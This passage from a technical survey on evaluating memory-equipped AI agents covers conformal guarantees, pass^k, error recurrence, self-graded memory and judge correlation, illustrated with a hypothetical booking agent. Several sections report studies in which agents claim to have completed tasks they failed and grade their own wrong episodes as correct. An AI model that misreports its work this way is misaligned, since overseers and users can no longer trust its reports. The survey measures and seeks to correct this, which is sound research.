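In principle, the company could treat a whole series as one case. It would start many copies of the agent from the same memory, give each one 20 bookings, and record the lowest probability assigned to any correct action in the series. The ranking argument would then cover new series run in the same way, even if the agent's memory changes during a series. For a 90% guarantee, the company would need at least nine series, or 180 fully labelled bookings, and with only nine the worst series would determine the threshold. The lowest probability over 20 bookings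 also tends to be lower than the probability for a single booking, so the agent would have to ask for help more often.

Weighting offers another way to handle change. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* gives recent cases more weight when setting the threshold. The bound, as *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) states it, is

P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α − Σᵢ wᵢ · d(Z, Zⁱ),

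where wᵢ is the normalised weight of past case i, Z is the full record including the new case, and Zⁱ is the same record with case i and the new case swapped. The total variation distance d is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two versions give to any event. Without any change over time, every distance is zero and weighting doesn't hurt the guarantee, as *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) notes.

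Suppose the company has 50 bookings from before the search page changed and 50 from after. Swapping the new booking with an old one gives a distance of 0.2, and swapping it with a recent one gives 0. The guarantee falls from 90% to 80% with equal weights, but only to 88.6% with a discount factor of 0.95. But the company has to fix the weights in advance, and it can't measure the distances from a single series. If the agent's memory makes each booking depend on the earlier ones, even swapping two recent bookings may give a large distance.

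### Adjusting the threshold as outcomes arrive

Gibbs and Candès avoid assumptions about the data by correcting the threshold after every outcome. Their method, adaptive conformal inference, keeps a running error level αₜ and updates it by

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where α is the intended error rate, errₜ is 1 if the last set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. A lower level makes the sets larger. With α = 0.1 and their step size of 0.005, each miss lowers the level by 0.0045 and each hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits balance one miss.

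Gibbs and Candès prove that after T predictions the average error rate differs from α by at most

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ)/(Tγ).

The proof shows that the level stays between −γ and 1 + γ. If the level falls below 0, the set includes every answer and can't miss, so the next update raises the level. If it rises above 1, the set is empty and must miss, so the next update lowers it. Because the level stays in this range, the number of misses stays close to the intended number. This holds for any sequence of outcomes, including one in which the agent's memory affects later outcomes.

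But the guarantee only becomes useful after many bookings. Starting from α₁ = 0.1 with a step size of 0.005, the error rate is guaranteed to be within 1.8 percentage points of the target after 10,000 bookings, but only within 18 points after 1,000. After 100 bookings, the bound is above 100 points, so it doesn't limit the error rate at all. A step size of 0.05 tightens the bound after 1,000 bookings to 1.9 points, but makes the threshold swing more widely.

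A long-run average also guarantees little about any one booking. A system could reach 90% by including every possible action nine times and none the tenth time. The method does better in practice. When Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the volatility of share prices, the error rate over two-year periods stayed within the range expected from chance. A fixed threshold repeatedly failed, for example for the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. The results were almost identical when they based each update on a weighted average of past errors, with weights that shrank by a factor of 0.95.

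### When outcomes arrive late or never

Adaptive conformal inference needs the outcome of each prediction before the next update. An employee may discover a booking error only at the airport, after the agent has made dozens of other bookings. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) points out that such delays can cause overshoot, because the system issues several predictions before it can observe the effect of a correction.

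El Halabi and Brandt study the case in which every outcome arrives τ predictions late. The updates then split into τ separate sequences. With a delay of five, for example, the first booking's outcome sets the level for the sixth, and the sixth's sets the level for the eleventh. Each sequence has 1/τ of the data, so the bound on the average error grows in proportion to the delay. For the company with 10,000 bookings, a delay of ten raises the bound from 1.8 to 18 percentage points. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) also finds constants that grow in proportion to the longest permitted delay.

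How much a delay hurts also depends on how quickly conditions change. El Halabi and Brandt use the ratio of the delay to the time over which past errors remain informative. If the correlation between errors shrinks by 5% per booking, 60% of it is left after ten bookings, and late feedback is still useful. If it shrinks by 40% per booking, less than 1% is left. In simulations, none of which involved an agent, the ratio explained performance well when the errors themselves were correlated over time, but less well when only the size of the errors was correlated or when conditions switched between distinct states.

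Some outcomes never arrive. If the company checks a random tenth of its bookings, it can correct for the unchecked ones by dividing each update by the probability of a check, as *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) does. Each checked booking then counts ten times, which keeps the long-run average on target but makes the threshold fluctuate more. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) also keeps a long-run guarantee when feedback is irregular.

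Complaints are a much worse source of outcomes than random checks. Suppose 10% of bookings fail, and employees report 80% of the failures but confirm only 20% of the successes. Failures then make up 31% of the known outcomes. Dividing by the average reporting rate doesn't remove this bias, because the reporting rate depends on the outcome. A company can also miss outcomes because it chooses not to follow up on them. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) considers systems that can't follow up on every pending prediction and must decide which ones to track and for how long.

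In the hardest case, nobody ever learns the outcome of a decision that the agent made alone. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) has the system hand over randomly chosen cases to learn the right answer, and make no prediction in those cases. The expected share of T cases handed over is T^(−1/3), which is 100 cases when T is 1,000. Expected coverage falls short of the target by an amount that shrinks at the same rate as T grows.

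This guarantee assumes that the whole sequence of cases is fixed in advance. That assumption can fail for the booking agent. If a travel manager takes over a booking and the agent stores the manager's answer, the handover changes how the agent handles later requests.

| Method | What it guarantees | Main assumption | Effect of late or missing outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted success rate | Nothing | The agent changes slowly | Slower response; bias if reporting depends on the outcome |
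| Hierarchical model | Correct probabilities if the model is right | Rates for task types follow the chosen distribution | The same, with rare types relying more on the common ones |
| Conformal sets for whole sequences | Success rate with human help | New episodes resemble the calibration episodes; help is correct | Calibration needs complete labels; later changes go unnoticed |
| Weighted conformal sets | Coverage minus a penalty for change | Weights chosen in advance; small distances for heavily weighted cases | The most relevant cases are missing |
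| Adaptive conformal inference | Average coverage in the long run | None about the data | Bound grows with delay; missing outcomes need known checking probabilities |

For a booking agent that keeps learning, adaptive conformal inference with random checks has the most suitable guarantee, but only over thousands of bookings. Over a few dozen, the company has to rely on a model of how success rates vary and change.

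### Succeeding every time

A common way to report repeated performance is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced it for customer service, where one success in several attempts isn't enough. The similarly named pass@k is the probability of at least one success. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the unbiased estimate of pass^k for that task is

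C(c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

*AgentWorld* (2026) describes an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts and interprets its estimated pass^8 of 1/45, or 2.2%, as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But an agent with a true success rate of 0.8 has a pass^8 of 0.8⁸, or 17%. With ten attempts, the estimate can only be 0 (seven or fewer successes), 2.2% (eight), 20% (nine) or 100% (ten). The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions, but for a single task it is very imprecise.

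Averages over hundreds of tasks are more informative. The table shows three models' results on ThinkingBox-Bench:

| Model | Average success rate | At least one success in 20 | Success in all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | not given here | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | not given here | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% |

Opus 5 leads Kimi-K3 by 9 points on average success but by 30 points on the share of tasks completed in all 20 attempts. Opus 5's failures are concentrated in some tasks, as in the earlier example of easy and hard trips, and it completes nearly half of all tasks every time.

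For the same reason, pass^k doesn't give the probability that a series of different tasks will all succeed. If a company gave Opus 5 twenty tasks drawn at random from this benchmark, the chance of all twenty succeeding would be about 0.665²⁰, or 0.03%. The 47.5% applies to a company that repeats one randomly chosen task twenty times. The eight users in a row in *AgentWorld* could be either case, depending on whether they all want the same thing.

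Pass^k also leaves out everything that carries over between episodes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the formula assumes exchangeable attempts, so earlier attempts must leave the external state unchanged. Li and colleagues therefore reset the databases and tools before every attempt. The formula uses only the number of successes, so an agent that fails five times and then succeeds five times has the same pass^k as one that succeeds five times and then fails five times.

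### Repeating avoidable mistakes

A test of memory can ask directly whether the agent repeats mistakes that its history should have prevented. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedMemory-Bench*, do this with 2,554 tasks in simulated homes. Each agent receives a history of earlier events, followed by a new task of up to eight actions. The error recurrence rate for a family of N tasks is

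ERR = (1/N) Σᵢ min(1, Eᵢ/max(1, Kᵢ)),

where Eᵢ is the number of avoidable mistakes in task i and Kᵢ is the number of decisions that depend on the history. Since Kᵢ is 1 in every task of the published version, the rate is simply the share of tasks with at least one such mistake. The overall score is the plain average of four families, each with its own definition of a mistake:

- Passive observation: looking for an object in the wrong kind of place, although the history showed where it was.
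- Dynamic tracking: going to an object's old location or another wrong place before its latest one.
- Interaction failure: repeating an action that had already failed, such as opening a container known to be unusable.
- Experience generalisation: putting an object where earlier corrections implied that it doesn't belong.

The recurrence rate should be read alongside the completion rate because they measure different things. An agent that looks for a book in its old box and then finds it on the desk has made an avoidable mistake but can still complete the task. An agent can also avoid repeating a mistake by failing in some other way. In the interaction-failure tasks, InternVL3-8B repeated a known failure in only 10% of cases but completed only 5% of tasks, while Qwen3-VL-32B repeated one in 25% of cases and completed 45% of tasks.

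Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average success rate, 64%, and a recurrence rate of 21%. Qwen3-VL-8B had an average success rate of 25% and a recurrence rate of 41%. Adding Liang and colleagues' memory system raised its success rate to 36% and lowered its recurrence rate to 28%. *BetaMem* (2026) later reported 38% and 25% for the same model with a different memory system.

"Recurrence" describes much of this only loosely. In the first two families, which make up 2,088 of the 2,554 tasks, the history needn't contain any mistake, and the test is whether the agent remembers a location. The benchmark also supplies the histories, rather than taking them from the agent's own earlier work. For the booking agent, a closer measure would be the share of opportunities in which it repeats an already corrected error. Counting opportunities matters because an agent that stops using an airline can't repeat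 its mistakes there, even if it has learned nothing.

### What a test over a series should report

Results by episode number show whether an agent's performance changes, but a single series can't show why. Later tasks may be easier, the tools may have changed, or the memory may have helped. To help distinguish these explanations, researchers can run several copies of the agent from the same starting point, give each copy the tasks in a different random order, and compare three conditions: no memory, a memory frozen at the start, and a memory that keeps updating.

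Existing tests use parts of this design. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) trains an agent's memory on some episodes, then freezes it for the test episodes. *What Should Embodied Agents Remember?* (2026) separates the phase in which an agent gains experience from the later requests that draw on it. The results below are invented to illustrate what the comparison adds. In them, all copies with a memory start with lessons from earlier bookings, and the airline changes its search page after booking 25.

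| Condition | Success, bookings 1–25 | Success, bookings 26–50 |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 78% | 70% |
| Frozen memory | 86% | 68% |
| Updating memory | 86% | 80% |

The first row shows that the bookings became harder, but a company that saw only the last row would conclude that its agent was getting worse. The old lessons had added 8 points, but in the second half they subtracted 2, and updating them added 12.

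Intervals for differences like these need to account for the dependence between episodes. ThinkingBox-Bench has 10,140 attempts per model, and treating them as independent would give Opus 5's success rate a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points. Li and colleagues instead resample whole tasks, keeping all 20 attempts at a task together, which gives a standard error of 1.9 points. So the 10,140 attempts are about as informative as 610 independent ones.

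When an agent keeps its memory between episodes, outcomes within a series can be correlated, so the researcher should resample whole series. Suppose an agent makes 50 bookings in each of ten series, and the success rates of the series follow a Beta(8,2) distribution. Outcomes within a series then have a correlation of 1/11, so the 500 bookings estimate the average success rate about as precisely as 92 independent bookings would. Adding more series improves precision far more than making each one longer. If all the series use the same tasks, the analysis must also account for differences between tasks.

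A report on many episodes should give the spread of failures across series as well as the average, because two failures in each of ten series and twenty failures in just one of them have the same average but are different risks. It should also show how far stated confidence was above or below the success rate in each period, so that overconfidence in one period doesn't cancel underconfidence in another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* lists the details needed to trace a change: the task and attempt, the versions and settings of the model, prompts, tools, memory and verifier, the budget, the number of steps taken, how the episode ended, and the rules for recovery and human involvement. It also includes failed attempts, recovery and human review in the cost per success.

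A company with one agent in service has only one series of episodes and can't rerun a past month. It can still send a copy of each new request to a frozen version of the agent in a test system and compare the results. To keep the comparison fair, it should choose at random which outcomes to check, before any of them are known.

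## What happens when an agent grades and reuses its own past episodes?

Many agents with a memory score each finished episode, store the record with its score, and retrieve that record when a similar task arrives. If a booking agent marks a failed booking as a success, it may repeat the mistake on the next similar trip.

Reusing past episodes can work well when they are graded correctly. In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025) stored only the episodes that the environment marked as successful. On new tasks, the success rate rose from 73% to 89% in ALFWorld and from 75% to 79% on InterCode-SQL, a set of database tasks.

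Even with correct scores, five runs of the same procedure on InterCode-SQL ended with noticeably different success rates. Sarukkai and colleagues attribute this to chance differences in the first records, which influence later ones. Some records correctly scored as successes also caused failures when the agent reused them, because the original episode had succeeded despite a bad decision. One of the researchers' remedies is to score each record by how often the agent succeeded after retrieving it.

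### Agents copy what they retrieve

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, compared four rules for adding records. They used three agents, which answered questions about patient records, planned a car's path and classified network attacks. Most of their experiments used GPT-4o mini, and each agent started with 100 or 180 records. The table shows the success rates:

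| What the agent adds to memory | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every episode | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Episodes that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Episodes that match the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing every episode was worse than storing none for two agents and made almost no difference for the third. Storing only the episodes that a language model approved greatly helped the agent working with patient records, but the driving agent performed worse than it had with its original memory. The last rule stands in for a careful human reviewer.

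Xiong and colleagues attribute these results to what they call experience-following, meaning that the more a new task resembles a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembles the stored output. They support this with running averages of both similarities, which is weak evidence because both averages change as the memory grows. In a more direct test, they replaced the retrieved driving paths with the correct ones. The success rate was higher from the start, and the gap widened over time for two of the rules (storing everything, and storing what a language model approved). This suggests that errors in the records were causing new errors, which the agent then stored.

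They also added random noise to the paths in the driving agent's initial memory. The agent's success rate dropped rapidly within 500 episodes. The drop shows the harm from copying bad records, but not from errors spreading from one record to the next, because the memory never changed.

Deleting records helps only if the scores are accurate. One rule deletes a record if the agent has retrieved it several times and the episodes that used it scored poorly on average. With scores based on known answers, this rule raised the success rate on patient records from 38.9% to 42.7% and on network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7%. With scores from a language model, it lowered the success rate on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%. A simpler rule deletes records that the agent has rarely retrieved lately. When additions were based on known answers, this rule removed 60–83% of the records and lowered the success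 rate by at most 1.5 percentage points.

An agent can also fail by copying a record that was correct when it was made. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had six models do tasks with a calendar, a task list and a mail client, then changed one detail of a tool without announcing it. In one case, they renamed the calendar's "attendees" field to "guests". The calendar still accepted requests with the old name but saved the event without any participants.

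Outdated experience did the clearest damage when a number's meaning changed and the documentation didn't explain the change. Agents without earlier experience succeeded in 63% of tasks, agents with valid experience in 100%, and agents with outdated experience in 23%. With complete documentation, agents with outdated experience still failed on most tasks, and they reported success in 347 of their 348 failed runs. If such an agent graded itself, it could store each failure as another example to follow.

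Experienced agents had largely stopped checking, and at most 6% looked at the documentation before their first change. Telling them to read back the saved result and correct it raised the success rate from 23% to 69% when the documentation was incomplete and from 46% to 91% when it was complete. This took more than twice as many model calls as a task with valid experience. The booking agent could do the same by opening each reservation after making it.

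### Agents overrate their own failures

Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, measure how far self-grades differ from the truth. The bias of a self-grade r is b = r − U, where U is 1 if the episode was right and 0 if it was wrong. Leniency is their term for the share of wrong episodes that the agent marks as right. On factual questions, leniency was 31% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 41% for GPT-5.4 and 54% for GPT-5.4-mini. They judged correctness differently for different models, so these figures can't be used to rank the models.

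Self-grades were even less informative on BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions that an agent answers by writing database queries. The agent approved 90% of its right answers but also 76% of its wrong ones. About 54% of its answers were right, so by Bayes' rule only 58% of the approved answers were right.

Agents also overstate their success to users. In Advani (2026), *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, agents from eight model families claimed to have completed the task in 45% of failed airline episodes and 47% of failed retail episodes on τ²-bench, but only 3% of failed telecom episodes. The simulated user in telecom can check the result independently, which may make false claims less likely, but the tasks differ in other ways too. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents explicitly claimed to have completed the review in 52.8% of the runs in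 which they hadn't.

### How overrated records gain influence

An overrated record can do more damage because the agent retrieves it more often or trusts it more. Asadolahi and colleagues define a record's influence as its probability of retrieval multiplied by the agent's trust in its score. Their first theorem shows that overrating wrong records multiplies their total influence by a factor A, relative to a memory whose scores are all correct. A is the product of a retrieval factor and a trust factor.

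For retrieval, they assume that the probability of choosing a record with score Q is proportional to e^(Q/T), where a smaller T favours high scores more strongly. With W wrong records that score b instead of 0, and R right ones that score 1, the retrieval factor is

A_ret = e^(b/T) · (W + R·e^(1/T)) / (W·e^(b/T) + R·e^(1/T)).

Suppose the booking agent has 80 right records and 20 wrong ones, and T = 1. With correct scores, it retrieves a wrong record 8% of the time. If it marks every wrong record as a success, it retrieves a wrong one 20% of the time, or 2.4 times as often. With T = 0.5, the same mistake makes it retrieve wrong records 6.1 times as often.

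If the agent retrieves records by similarity alone, the retrieval factor is 1. But the agent may still see each score and trust a record marked "success" more than one marked "failure". If it follows 60% of records marked "success" and 20% of those marked "failure", marking a wrong record as a success triples its influence. When scores affect both retrieval and trust, and T = 1, the wrong records have about seven times the influence they would have with correct scores.

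The theorem assumes that agents trust high scores more, so we need experiments to measure the size of the effect. It also compares two fixed memories, so to find out whether errors build up, we need a model in which the agent keeps adding records.

### What makes a good check?

Asadolahi and colleagues argue that having a second model grade the records helps only if its score V correlates strongly with the truth U. The second model's error, ν = V − U, must also have little correlation with the self-grade's bias b. Otherwise, the second model approves the same wrong records that the agent overrated.

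Suppose the booking agent pays for a flight on the wrong Tuesday and writes a confident confirmation. A second language model that reads the log may also accept the confirmation as correct. Comparing the reservation with the employee's calendar can also give a wrong result, but for different reasons.

The benefit of a check has an exact form. Suppose that the correction moves each stored score Q part of the way towards V, and write ν = βb + η, where β measures how strongly the check repeats the bias and η is the rest of its error. The largest possible reduction in the variance of the bias is

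(1 − β)²·Var(b)² / ((1 − β)²·Var(b) + Var(η)), for β < 1.

If Var(η) is half of Var(b), a check can remove 67% of the variance when β = 0, 33% when β = 0.5, and 7% when β = 0.8. When β is 1 or more, any correction makes the scores worse. By Asadolahi and colleagues' formula, a partly dependent check can still help, although they describe independence as necessary.

They tested several checks on 300 factual answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 had written and graded. The last column shows how much each correction raised the correlation between the stored scores and the truth, which was 0.22 to begin with:

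| Check | Correlation of its error with the self-grade's bias | Correlation with the truth | Gain after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku answers again | −0.03 | 0.10 | +0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.11 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.32 | 0.18 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 0.29 | +0.10 |
| Mean of the three GPT models | 0.33 | 0.20 | +0.05 |
| Check against retrieved evidence | 0.05 | 0.76 | +0.59 |

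The larger GPT models tracked the truth better than the smallest one, but their errors were also more closely related to Haiku's. Averaging all three didn't help, because the two larger models tended to make the same mistakes. Checking answers against retrieved evidence worked far better than any of them.

This experiment can't show how much independence matters on its own, because the only successful check was also by far the most accurate, and the gains follow the correlation with the truth fairly closely. Two models' errors can also be moderately correlated without shared blind spots, because both errors are calculated by subtracting the same U. Suppose two graders each approve 40% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones, and otherwise judge independently. The graders' errors have a correlation of 0.27 if half of the answers are right, and 0.09 if only a tenth are. Only 15 of the 144 answers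 that Haiku had approved were right, so this effect probably explains only part of the 0.31 correlation for GPT-5.4.

Other studies give stronger evidence that capable models make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91–93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Five smaller open-weight models averaged 66% accuracy and an error correlation of 0.20.

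A panel of n judges is worth roughly n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The three leading models are therefore worth about 1.4 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that nine models from seven families were worth about 2.2 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges would almost never have all been wrong together. But more independence doesn't always make a panel more accurate. Hossain and colleagues combined leading and open-weight models into a panel worth 3.8 independent judges, yet it was slightly less accurate than the three leading models alone (91.5% compared with 93.3%).

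Judging an agent's whole episode is harder than comparing two responses. In *AgentRewardBench* (2025), at least 30% of the web episodes each language-model judge approved had failed. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested newer models as judges on 292 episodes from the same benchmark. Of the episodes these judges approved, 77–89% had succeeded, but the judges rejected 35–65% of all successful episodes.

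A judge can make the same mistake as the agent it grades. Advani tested whether five judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3-mini, could distinguish real successes from false claims of success on τ²-bench. No combination of judge and prompt had an AUROC above 0.65, because the judges treated confident closing messages as evidence that the agent had completed the task. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on new tasks, but it needed past episodes with known outcomes.

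Several records that agree may also share one source. *When Not to Write Memory* (2026) warns that similar records from different agents can come from the same prompt, tool or context. If the booking agent copies one wrong fare rule into ten records, the ten records agree but provide no more evidence than the first.

### A small model of record quality

The following model, with invented numbers, illustrates how a check affects the memory over time. Before each booking, the agent retrieves one record at random from a large memory in which new records gradually replace old ones. A wrong record leads to an error 60% of the time and a right one 10% of the time. If p is the share of wrong records, the error rate is

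e = 0.1 + 0.5p.

If the agent stores every episode, the share of wrong records among the new ones equals its error rate, which is 0.1 + 0.5p when a share p of the records in memory is wrong. The memory settles where p = 0.1 + 0.5p, with 20% wrong records and a 20% error rate. If the memory starts with only correct records and the agent replaces all of them each round, the share of wrong records rises to 10%, then 15%, then 17.5%.

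Now suppose that a check rejects 80% of wrong records and no right ones. The memory then settles where

p = 0.2e / (0.2e + 1 − e),

which gives about 2.5% wrong records and an error rate of about 11%. If the check also rejected half of the right records, the share of wrong ones would rise to 5.5%. The low approval rates in *To Jev or Not to Jev* therefore matter for the quality of a memory as well as its size.

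So far, the check misses wrong records at random. Suppose instead that it always misses the same kind of mistake. The agent makes a new mistake in 10% of bookings, whichever record it retrieves, and after a wrong record it copies the old mistake in another 50%. The check catches 80% of the new mistakes. But the mistakes that it misses are ones it can't recognise, so it also misses every copy of them. In that case,

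p = (0.02 + 0.5p) / 0.92,

and the share of wrong records settles at 4.8%, almost twice as high as with random misses. The difference is much larger if the agent copies more faithfully, so that a wrong record leads to an error 95% of the time:

| What the agent stores | Wrong records (60% lead to error) | Error rate | Wrong records (95% lead to error) | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 20% | 20% | 67% | 67% |
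| What passes a check that misses errors at random | 2.5% | 11% | 2.7% | 12% |
| What passes a check that misses every copied error | 4.8% | 12% | 29% | 34% |

If a company tested the check only on new mistakes, the check would catch 80% of them in both cases. The company would have to test it on mistakes the agent had copied from its memory to see the difference. Such faithful copying is realistic in some settings. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues with incomplete documentation, every agent with outdated experience began by using the old meaning.

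Real agents retrieve similar records instead of random ones, so a mistake may spread only among similar tasks. The booking agent could then have a low overall error rate and still get nearly every rail ticket wrong.

### Correcting the scores on BIRD

Asadolahi and colleagues tested their correction with an agent that retrieves the four most similar past questions, makes a plan, writes a database query, grades it and stores the result. The corrected version changes a record's score from "right" to "wrong" if any of these checks raises an alarm:

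- The query fails, takes too long or gives different results when run twice.
- The result is empty, although the question calls for an answer.
- The query searches for a name or other value that doesn't appear in the question, which may mean that the agent copied it from an old record.

None of these checks requires knowing the right answer. The booking agent could similarly look for missing reservation numbers, or for a city that appears in neither the request nor the employee's replies.

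Such a check can miss many wrong records and still help if most of its alarms are correct. If correcting a wrong record brings a gain g and wrongly marking down a good one causes a loss h, the correction helps on average when the share of correct alarms is above h/(g + h), which is 50% when g and h are equal. On BIRD, 90% of the checks' alarms were correct.

The share of questions answered correctly was:

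| Agent | First run | Second run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| Self-graded memory | 53.8% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Corrected memory | 55.7% | 58.1% | 56.9% |

Self-graded memory was better than no memory, even though 42% of the records the agent had marked as right were wrong. A flawed record isn't always harmful, because a similar query may show which tables to use even if its final answer is wrong.

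The gain from the correction was 1.9 percentage points in one run and 3.9 in the other. Both 95% intervals exclude zero, but two runs are too few to show how much the gain varies. Unlike the self-graded agent, the corrected agent also had information about what happened when its queries ran. An agent without memory could have used the same information to retry a failed query immediately, but the experiment didn't test this.

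Asadolahi and colleagues also used the BIRD results to test whether errors build up through memory. The error rate was 32% when none of the retrieved records was wrongly marked as right, and it rose to 61% when all were. Using this relationship and the approval rates, a general version of the model above predicts that 45% of trusted records will be wrong, close to the actual 42%. The model predicts 28% without feedback from memory.

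This match is weaker evidence than it looks. The agent's overall error rate was about 46%, and it approved 76% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones. Those rates alone imply that 42% of approved records are wrong, whatever caused the errors. The 28% figure is based on an assumed error rate of 32% with clean records, but the agent without memory made errors 48% of the time. Good examples may explain some of that difference, but questions that resemble correctly answered ones are probably also easier, and comparing questions within three broad difficulty levels may not remove this effect.

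### Giving memories too much or too little weight

Even a memory with correct records helps only if the model gives each one the right weight. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MEMCALIB*, test this with questions about health, general assistance and coding. Each question comes with passages of memory that contain several separate statements, and the model should use each statement in one of three ways:

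- Ignore: the statement should leave no trace in the answer.
- Bound: it should support one part of the answer.
- Control: it should determine an important conclusion.

Suppose an employee asks the booking agent for the cheapest flight to Lisbon. Her visit to Porto last year should not affect the booking, her preference for aisle seats should affect only the seat, and her need for a wheelchair-accessible connection should rule out some flights.

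Another language model judged how each answer had used each statement. On 150 of these judgements, it agreed with a person 96.7% of the time. The table shows results for five of the nine models:

| Model | Every statement used correctly | At least one given too much weight | At least one given too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28% | 53% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 65% | 38% |
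| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 18% | 68% | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15% | 50% | 62% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 12% | 80% | 31% |

Eight of the nine models gave memories too much weight more often than too little, and Qwen3-8B did the opposite. The first column is a strict measure, because an answer fails if the model misuses even one statement. All the models ran without extended reasoning, so the results may not apply to agents that reason before they act.

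MemCalib tests relevance more than truth, and its memories come from question-and-answer datasets instead of an agent's own episodes. A model that did well on it could still follow a relevant but incorrect booking record that had been marked as a success.

With each standard training method that Cao and colleagues tried, at least one of three models made one error less often but the other more often. They therefore developed a method that rewards reducing each error separately. It removes statements from the memory and measures how the probability of each word in the answer changes, which shows where a statement influenced the answer. This method reduced both errors in all three models. After this training, Qwen3-8B used every statement correctly in 68% of its answers, compared with 58% after the best alternative.

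## When do lessons from past episodes help, and when do they spread mistakes?

If a payment fails, the booking agent can store the record of the episode or a lesson such as "this airline rejects the company card". The lesson is shorter and easier to act on, but it can be false even if the record is accurate.

Written lessons of this kind go back to Reflexion, a 2023 method in which an agent retries a failed task with written criticism of its earlier attempt. An overly general lesson does little harm there, because the agent applies it only to the task it came from and finds out at once whether it helps. Later systems also retrieve lessons for different tasks, so the agent can apply a lesson where it doesn't fit and no longer finds out at once whether it helped. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) tested Reflexion on new tasks with three models. Reflexion's average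 success rate was 53%, compared with 41% for a basic agent without memory, so reflections can help beyond the task that produced them.

### What one episode can support

The record of a failed payment describes one event, but a lesson such as "this airline always rejects the company card" also covers future bookings. Suppose that 2% of airlines always reject the card, and that payments to the others fail 5% of the time for temporary reasons. After one failed payment, the probability that this airline always rejects the card is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 29%. After a second, independent failure, it is 89%. An agent that writes the lesson after the first failure will be wrong about seven times in ten.

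The cause of a failure is often unclear even with the full record. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hippo* that an agent may have failed because its plan was bad or because it carried out a good plan badly. Successes can mislead too. In their tests on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, the answer "N/A" sometimes counted as correct even though the agent had not finished searching. A lesson from that episode could teach the agent to stop searching early.

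Cao, Deng and colleagues (2025) found in *Remember Me, Refine Me* that storing lessons from every new episode often worked less well than storing lessons only from successes. They suggest that a single failure gives too little context to explain what went wrong. Their method therefore keeps a lesson from a failure only if the agent then succeeds within three tries using it. This test is weak because the agent can succeed by luck. If it would succeed in 40% of retries without any lesson, a useless lesson has a 1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78% chance of passing.

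Success on the original task is also weak evidence of where else a lesson applies. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, tested free-text lessons on similar tasks, on tasks that only looked similar, and on tasks that the agent could already do. Many lessons improved performance on the similar tasks but reduced it on those that only looked similar. Broad lessons did more harm than specific ones, and adding a condition to a lesson often removed the harm while keeping much of the benefit.

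Wrong lessons don't always do measurable damage. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write pairs of skills for 30 AppWorld tasks, one with a correct rule and one with an incorrect rule. Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded in 23% of the tasks without skills, 40% with the correct ones and 20% with the incorrect ones. The drop from 23% to 20% is about one task, which could easily be chance. But this test measured only the immediate effect of a wrong rule, before the agent had written new lessons from the resulting episodes.

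### How a deleted error can return

Wang and colleagues use the term "error reproduction" for a loop in which a faulty lesson influences an episode, and the record of that episode leads to the same faulty lesson. Suppose the booking agent stores "this airline rejects the company card" after a brief outage and books with other airlines for the next two months. A developer then deletes the rule, but the next time a model looks for patterns in the records, it finds one failed payment to this airline and dozens of successful bookings with others, and it may write the same rule again. To break the loop, the developer would also have to deal with the records and any other lessons drawn from them.

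Three probabilities describe one pass through this loop:

- q is the probability that the records behind a new lesson include an episode in which the agent had a faulty lesson in its context;
- α is the probability that the new lesson is faulty, given that they do;
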